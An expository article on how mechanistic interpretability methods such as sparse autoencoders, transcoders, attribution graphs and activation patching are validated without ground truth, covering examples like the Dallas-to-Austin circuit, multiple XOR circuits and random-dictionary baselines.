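# Validating interpretability methods without ground truth for a model's internal circuits

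## How a circuit explanation is built and what is missing to check it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. For a language model, the result is usually a circuit explanation, which describes the internal parts of the model that produced a particular piece of text and how those parts affected one another. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it while it runs, but nobody has ground truth for the explanation, meaning an independently known correct answer to check it against.

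A language model receives text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which do this in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position on its own, using many simple units called neurons. The values these parts take on a given input are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the input and everything the attention heads and MLPs have added up to that point. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

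The most widely studied example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When a user enters "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how it does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model could produce "Austin" either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by memorising the ending of a similar sentence in training.

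### Extracting features

A concept such as "Texas" is hard to find in single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common but unproven explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units of internal activity that they can treat as representing one thing. A feature may be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or an entry in a learned dictionary.

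The standard way to learn such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here h is the activation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The encoder matrix E and the function σ, which sets negative or small values to zero, turn h into z, a much longer list that is almost all zeros. This list is the sparse code. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one dictionary entry, and ĥ, the reconstruction, adds up the columns whose entries in z are not zero. The vectors b and c are constant offsets. In the basic version, training minimises

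‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the summed size of the entries in z, pushes the network to use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term depends on whether a dictionary entry means anything to a person or whether the model uses it.

A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE but a different target. Its encoder takes an MLP's input and its decoder predicts that MLP's output, so it imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs its own input. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that an average of 235 features are active on each token.

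For the Dallas prompt, this stage outputs a list of the unnamed features active at each token and their strengths. The list depends on the unit chosen. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used raw MLP neurons instead of a learned dictionary to trace 50 questions of the Dallas type through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Extraction can fail through feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. If a "Texas" feature similarly failed to activate for Dallas, the Texas step would be missing from every later stage of the analysis, even if the model had used it.

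### Tracing influence

Attribution is an estimate of how much one internal component contributed to another, or to the output. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model, a copy of the original with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The copy only roughly reproduces the original's outputs. With the largest transcoder they trained for an 18-layer research model, the copy and the original had the same top next token on half of a varied set of prompts.

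Ameisen and colleagues make a closer copy of the original model for a single prompt, called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns (which tokens each head drew on) and the rescaling factors between layers at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because it is built to match, the match is not evidence that it uses the same mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that the two models may still compute the answer differently.

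With those parts frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product,

A = a × w

where a is the activation of the source feature and w is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature had activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2. All the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input, which switches the feature on if it passes a threshold.

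The network of these influences is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph is a circuit, a subset of components and connections proposed as responsible for a behaviour. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step route.

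Because an attribution graph freezes attention, it doesn't explain why an attention head attends to a particular word. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention head looks back at the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", which matches the current word. The graph for this prompt omits that match. It correctly shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier one, but this explains almost nothing about how the model made the prediction.

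### Putting it into words

The graph's features so far have only numbers, so researchers have to label them in natural language to turn the graph into an explanation. They usually base each label on the text snippets where the feature is most active and the output words it promotes. Because many features overlap, researchers also group them into supernodes and treat each group as playing one role. "Texas" in the Dallas graph is a supernode, and researchers have to judge which features belong in it. In another graph, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" in a "Michael Jordan" group, reasoning that it shared the aspect relevant to that prompt.

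*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that labelling a graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours, and uses a language model to do it for about 5 to 60 cents. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling differently, by grouping components according to which input tokens drive them and which output words they make more or less likely. Automation matters because the method has spread. Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting features, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, with public tools for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

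Researchers can mislabel features even in easy cases. On the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Working from text snippets, Ameisen and colleagues first labeled features like this one "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to follow. But the feature represents the final digits being added, not the final digit of the sum. They could catch the mistake because two-digit addition has only 10,000 cases, few enough to plot the feature's response to every one. A feature labeled "Texas" can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of the inputs to test.

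### Intervening on the model

A graph drawn from a replacement model is a hypothesis about the original, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as one. The main way to test it is to change something inside the original model and watch the output. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a set of components S on an input x as

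effect = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

where M is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Austin" over some other answer.

Ablation is the same operation used to remove a component's contribution, and removal can be defined in several ways. Zero ablation sets the "Texas" features to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many prompts. Resampling ablation sets them to their values on another prompt, such as one about Oakland. Ablation is also used to compute faithfulness, the usual score for a whole circuit, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

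Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention than ablation, setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

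These results are good evidence that the graph reflects something real in the model, but they are less exact than they may look. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where zeroing a cluster of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The cluster clearly carries information about the state, but "Austin" is still the most likely answer without it. The model might have a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, other neurons might also encode Texas, or the cluster boundary might be in the wrong place, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. Because the cluster merges Dallas with Texas, it also can't show that the model went from one to the other.

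### Three meanings of "correct"

The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is ground truth for the task, and anyone can look up such facts in an atlas for as many cities as a researcher wants to test.

Checking the answer "Austin" against an atlas does not show whether the model reached it by way of Texas, because the output would be the same either way. That requires ground truth for the mechanism. The model's internals are an enormous set of numbers, and the right description of those numbers is what is in dispute. An annotator would have to work out the true mechanism from features, attributions and labels, which are what the ground truth was supposed to test.

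People also can't write the answer key from how they would solve the problem themselves. Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper adds the last digits and carries the one. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths, one computing the last digit and others the rough size of the sum, which combine at the end. Anyone checking that explanation against schoolbook addition would have rejected it. Asking the model how it got the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Barez and colleagues review the evidence that models can report on their own computation and find it possible for certain tasks but not reliable.

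A model's mistakes can help show whether a circuit captures the model's mechanism or only performs the same task. A circuit that captures the model's computation should reproduce its errors as well as its correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested, both hand-built and automatically extracted, often reproduce the model's correct answers much better than its specific errors. A test set containing only questions the model answers correctly would have hidden this difference.

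Plausibility means that human readers agree an explanation sounds right. It is the easiest of the three to obtain and probably the easiest to mistake for evidence about mechanism. Barez and colleagues complain that the field focuses more on whether explanations are understandable than on whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive ones. Lindsey and colleagues candidly report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this figure reflects their own judgment and doesn't show that the graphs are faithful. The Dallas story is especially easy to accept because it is exactly what a reader expects to find.

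### One score, several possible faults

Each stage uses the previous stage's output. Attribution can only connect features in the dictionary, and labels can only describe features that remain after pruning. An error from an early stage therefore looks the same in the finished explanation as an error from a later one.

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about countries, and ran them through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then checked whether their automatic labeller produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It did so for 97. For two of the three misses, a person going through the graph found the right features there, ungrouped, so the error was in the labelling. The remaining graph had no such feature. The dictionary may have lacked one, or pruning may have removed it, since they kept only the 40 to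 80 or so most influential nodes. The model may also have answered without the intermediate step, in which case the graph was right and should not have been marked as a miss. The score of 97 does not distinguish among these causes. It also relies on geography for the expected intermediate answers, which assumes that a two-step question has a two-step mechanism. Patel and colleagues tested that assumption separately for the groups they found. Suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

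One error can also hide another. If a label makes a feature with no clear meaning seem to have one, a poor graph will look convincing, and the reader can't tell from the finished diagram that anything is wrong.

The scoring of explanations can itself be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to explain features, with another language model as judge. A manual check of 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero found that more than half of the zeros were not due to errors by the explaining model. In 43.5% of cases the fault lay in the reference label, which an automatic pipeline had written, and in 11% the judge was wrong. About 27% were plain errors by the explaining model, and a further 18% were its errors on features that fire too rarely to characterise well.

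## Whether a model has one correct circuit

Ground truth for a model's circuits may be missing because nobody has found the correct circuit, or because there isn't a single correct one. If only one circuit is correct, two researchers who report different circuits for the same behaviour can't both be right, and better methods should lead them to the same one. But if many circuits are correct, both researchers may be right, and when a method returns only one circuit, the choice is partly accidental.

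Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the researcher's assumptions leave only one possible value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability. A researcher fixes the behaviour to explain, the level of detail and the tests that an explanation must pass. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate passes. Two candidates conflict if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

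### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is a logic function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has more than one recipe:

- the OR/AND recipe: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- the one-sided recipe: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
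| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two recipes differ only in their intermediate values. Both give the outputs in the last column for all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs alone can tell them apart.

Suppose a network has two internal units. Either the first holds "A or B" and the second holds "A and B", or the first holds "A and not B" and the second holds "B and not A". Activation patching can show which. We run the network on A = 1, B = 0, but replace the first unit's value with its value from a run on A = 0, B = 1. If the first unit holds "A or B", its value is 1 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. If it holds "A and not B", its value drops from 1 to 0. The second unit is still at 0, so the output changes to 0.

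The test gives a clear result only because each unit holds one known value. A real neuron takes a range of values, and researchers have to decide what they represent. If A and B are each 0 or 1, a neuron whose activation is A + B can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an "A or B" neuron, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an "A and B" neuron. A network with spare neurons may also contain the intermediate values of both recipes at once.

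### Counting every subcircuit

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough to test every subcircuit, so they ran each one with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, keeping only interpretations in which every gate was consistent with the gates feeding it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, giving about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

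They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. An assignment of intermediate values to neurons passed if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 assignments that passed, including some for each algorithm.

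The 159 placements are harder to dismiss than the 85 circuits, because they passed the kind of causal test that separated the two recipes on paper. A subcircuit can get XOR right fairly easily, since XOR has only four input combinations.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. These counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. In the algorithm-first search, the median rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once (up to four) reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

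Many circuits were equally small, so choosing the simplest did not leave a single candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from Méloux's group, argues that interpretability has a similar problem and a deeper one.

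The argument starts from the claim that standard methods give plausible findings even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper relies on earlier studies for most methods, including SAEs and circuit discovery. Its own experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. One set predicted whether a film review was positive, using activations from BERT, an older language model from Google. These probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in its representation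 before the first layer, and random layers pass it along.

From this the paper concludes that a finding needs an explicit alternative hypothesis, such as "a random network would have given this result too". The test it proposes is short:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks tried, and k is the number on which the method scores at least as well as on the real model. Twenty random networks are enough to get p just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some results pass the test. For example, probes predicting the latitude and longitude of place names from Pythia-160m, a small open research model, did clearly better on its final layers than on copies with randomised layers.

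Beating random networks shows that there is something to explain, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is the right one. The paper's remaining premise is that several incompatible explanations often fit equally well. It scores an explanation e by

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

A question might be "what would the output be if this neuron were set to zero?", and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if only one candidate reaches the lowest L. The main evidence that it often isn't identifiable is the XOR count and findings that other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated component. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report which questions they used, how uncertain the result is, and every explanation they could not rule out.

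Each premise has decent support, though for circuits it comes mostly from toy networks. The link between the premises is less well supported. The paper names non-identifiability as the common cause of these failures, yet by its own account its opening demonstration on a random BERT combines uncorrected statistics with a measurement that doesn't match the claim. Researchers could fix both of those problems and still find 85 circuits for XOR, and they could still report chance findings even if every question had a unique answer.

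### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that do the same task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used the field's most common test task, in which the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored 100%. The circuits shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of all the connections in either and close to what chance would produce. As Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of three connections,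 and could still find good circuits after forbidding any one of the three.

Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when someone ablates the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because they are part of how the model normally runs. Their evidence for this claim is weaker than their evidence that the circuits exist. Each circuit got its perfect score with the rest of the model switched off, which shows that the circuit can do the task, but not that the intact model uses it. Removing the smaller circuit from the full model also leaves over 90% of the larger one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, so the larger circuit did not keep working as a second route. And a search that can choose freely among more than 30,000 connections might assemble a working circuit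 that the model never uses. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would help test this possibility.

A smaller experiment avoids some of these doubts by leaving the rest of the model running. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with an intermediate answer, such as a riddle about The Lion King that leads through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, such as Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

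Such alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it had high confidence (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. If two answers are nearly tied, many small changes will switch the model's answer, so part of the apparent redundancy may only reflect how close the two answers were.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

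Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this by keeping the task fixed and varying only word frequency. The task is copying: after a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. The words came from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed them. The circuits were extracted with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output. Running it three times for each of the five word conditions, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

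Most of the difference between circuits from different word-frequency bands came from repeating the extraction procedure. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections, which made them look specialised. But two circuits from the same band, extracted from fresh samples of words, shared only 38.5%. Word frequency also had a small but statistically reliable effect in every model.

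Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences mattered. They added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band to a core of connections found in all five conditions. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When they copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, those models gave the answer belonging to the copied state at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts were in the same band. A smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

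A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. On those six, the same procedure clearly separated the circuits. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on a scale from 0 to 1, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

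This is good evidence that circuits with different connections do not necessarily use different mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They compared only connections between whole components, so they could have missed circuits using different features inside the same component.

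The way researchers run a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm rejected. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of Makou and colleagues' common core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Even whether two circuits overlap depends on what researchers count. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. Because they generated the proofs from fixed rules, they could rule out changes in the task as the cause of any difference.

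The ten most-connected attention heads in each circuit overlapped by 0.666, but this is poor evidence that the two models use similar circuits, because the score depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked them in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. The higher overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between repeated extractions from the sparse model is also weak evidence of similarity, since random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

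Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of starting the models' reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking was the same when they repeated the extraction. So a claim about circuit size can be reproducible even when a claim about which parts are in the circuit is not.

Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism also depends on the unit used to compare their circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within the same model. In the Gemma-2 models, one extraction method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 when the units were whole components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for the Mary-and-John task were identical. When the units were neurons, overlap was at most 0.19 in every model tested, except for one pair of related question sets.

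### Whether non-uniqueness matters, and whether it can shrink

Several explanations can be true together if they describe a network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler model that reproduces a circuit's output at a chosen level of abstraction, so choosing another level gives another interpretation. The copying circuits fit this view well. Their connections vary, but their common core contains most of the heads for a familiar two-step procedure. Some heads record which token came before each position, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. There may be one correct description at the level of this procedure.

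This doesn't help with XOR, where the two recipes are at the same level but compute different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed to exclude the easy cases. They also consider a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. Whether that is enough depends on the use. One working route is enough to steer a model's answer, but anyone who wants to be sure that a behaviour is gone has to find every route to it.

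Stronger interventions might also eliminate some of the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". The output stays correct when either unit alone is ablated to zero. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all pass the usual test, and preferring the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out {B}, because the real network outputs 1 but {B} predicts 0. The matching test on B rules out {A}, so only {A, B} remains. In general, if some candidate passes every test, adding tests can reduce the number of perfect candidates but not increase it.

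*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on this problem, describes an experiment on a toy logic-gate network. Patching the values inside each candidate circuit from one input to another left several candidates tied. Patching everything outside the circuit singled out one set of neurons, because this tests whether the rest of the network also contributes. But those neurons could be wired in several ways, and the top-ranked wirings all tied.

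In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and patching also relies on assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of published interpretability work, lists several assumptions that researchers seldom state, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats a circuit-discovery result as the effect of the particular ablation used, not yet as a unique location for the behaviour. In the two-unit network, a researcher who had run only the ablations could correctly report that either unit is enough, but couldn't tell which of the three circuits is the right one.

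## Whether extracted features are the model's own

A circuit connects units that a researcher has already chosen. If those units are entries in a learned dictionary, the circuit can be wrong even if the tracing is done correctly, because the model may not use those entries.

A dictionary achieves reconstruction if its entries add up to the activation, and recovery if they match the units the model itself uses. SAE training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and researchers hope that recovery follows.

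The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

E is an average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. For recovery, researchers take a true feature direction f and find the dictionary entry closest to it:

recovery(f) = max over j of (f · dⱼ) / (‖f‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Here dⱼ is the j-th entry, and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Researchers can compute explained variance on a real model, but they can't compute recovery for a language model because that requires f, which they don't have.

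### How an accurate dictionary can be wrong

Concepts often form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of "golden retriever", a type of "dog", which is a type of "animal". Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, d for dogs and r for golden retrievers, and that text about a golden retriever produces the activation d + r. A correct dictionary reconstructs this activation from two entries, d and r, each at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2.

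If a merged entry, (d + r)/√2, replaces the entry r, it rebuilds the same activation on its own, at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, because every golden retriever is a dog, and the penalty is lower, so training favours the wrong dictionary. The "dog" entry then responds to poodles and beagles but not to golden retrievers, an effect called feature absorption.

In this example, the recovery score for "golden retriever" is only 0.71. The score for "dog" is a perfect 1, because that entry still points in the right direction. But the "dog" entry is inactive when it should be active, and a test that checks only directions will miss this.

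Feature splitting is a related problem. A small dictionary may have one entry for "dog" while a larger one has a separate entry for each breed. All of these entries may be accurate, so it is less clear that anything has gone wrong, but a researcher still has to decide whether the model uses a general concept of dogs or separate concepts for each breed. Explained variance doesn't help with this decision, because larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better.

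Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also changes its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations share only about 30% of their features. If the features were simply the model's own units, retraining should recover a much larger share of them.

### Testing recovery on made-up activations

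In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how well SAEs recover known features from synthetic activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries, neither of which is known for a real model.

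The four kinds differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold that an entry has to pass. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

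Features in real models vary greatly in how often they appear, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the most common features could be about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The training objective would lead one to expect this, because a feature that appears three times in a million activations adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE gains very little by giving it an entry.

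### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues could not measure recovery, so they used null baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of the dictionary held at random values. If the standard scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, a normally trained SAE should beat these clearly. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: each entry's direction is random and never changes.
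- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and directions.

The SAEs were compared on explained variance and three other scores. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use an entry's label to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the single entry that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing transfers entries from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

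In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline figure is from the baseline that did best on that score, and no single baseline matched all three figures. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with about 160 active entries per token.

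| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result casts the most doubt on the score it tests. Entries with random directions achieved most of the trained entries' improvement over chance. The dictionary has 73,728 entries and the test picks the best one for each concept, so some entry will do fairly well by luck.

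"Match" overstates the overall result, though. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, across two SAE types and three layers in two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons on probing and 20 on editing, and it scored higher on explained variance in all 30.

Similar editing scores don't always mean much either. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and classified at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages whether the target attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

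### How random the soft-frozen baseline is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on interpretability and editing, so it matters whether it counts as random. Each entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any direction chosen in advance. Training can raise that similarity to about 0.6 while keeping the entry within the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

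Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that, for a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction, the chance that any of the 73,728 entries matches it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But this only rules out an entry that points exactly at the feature. An entry with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature may be enough to shift the model's answer.

The tests with tighter limits are more informative. At a limit of 0.95, which lets an entry reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a chosen direction, the editing score fell slightly, from 0.728 to 0.681. With no movement allowed and the same kind of random start, it dropped to 0.562. So causal editing seems to need some learning, but surprisingly little. The probing score showed no such trend. It was 0.637 at the 0.95 limit and 0.669 with no movement.

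Both decoder baselines also train the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when each entry is active. Labels and probes depend on when an entry is active and much less on its direction, so the frozen encoder is the better control for those two scores. It did noticeably worse on interpretability: only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The experiments give good reason not to accept high scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's features. They don't show that trained SAEs have failed to find those features, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods rather than judging SAEs themselves. The experiments also didn't test transcoders, which most attribution graphs use.

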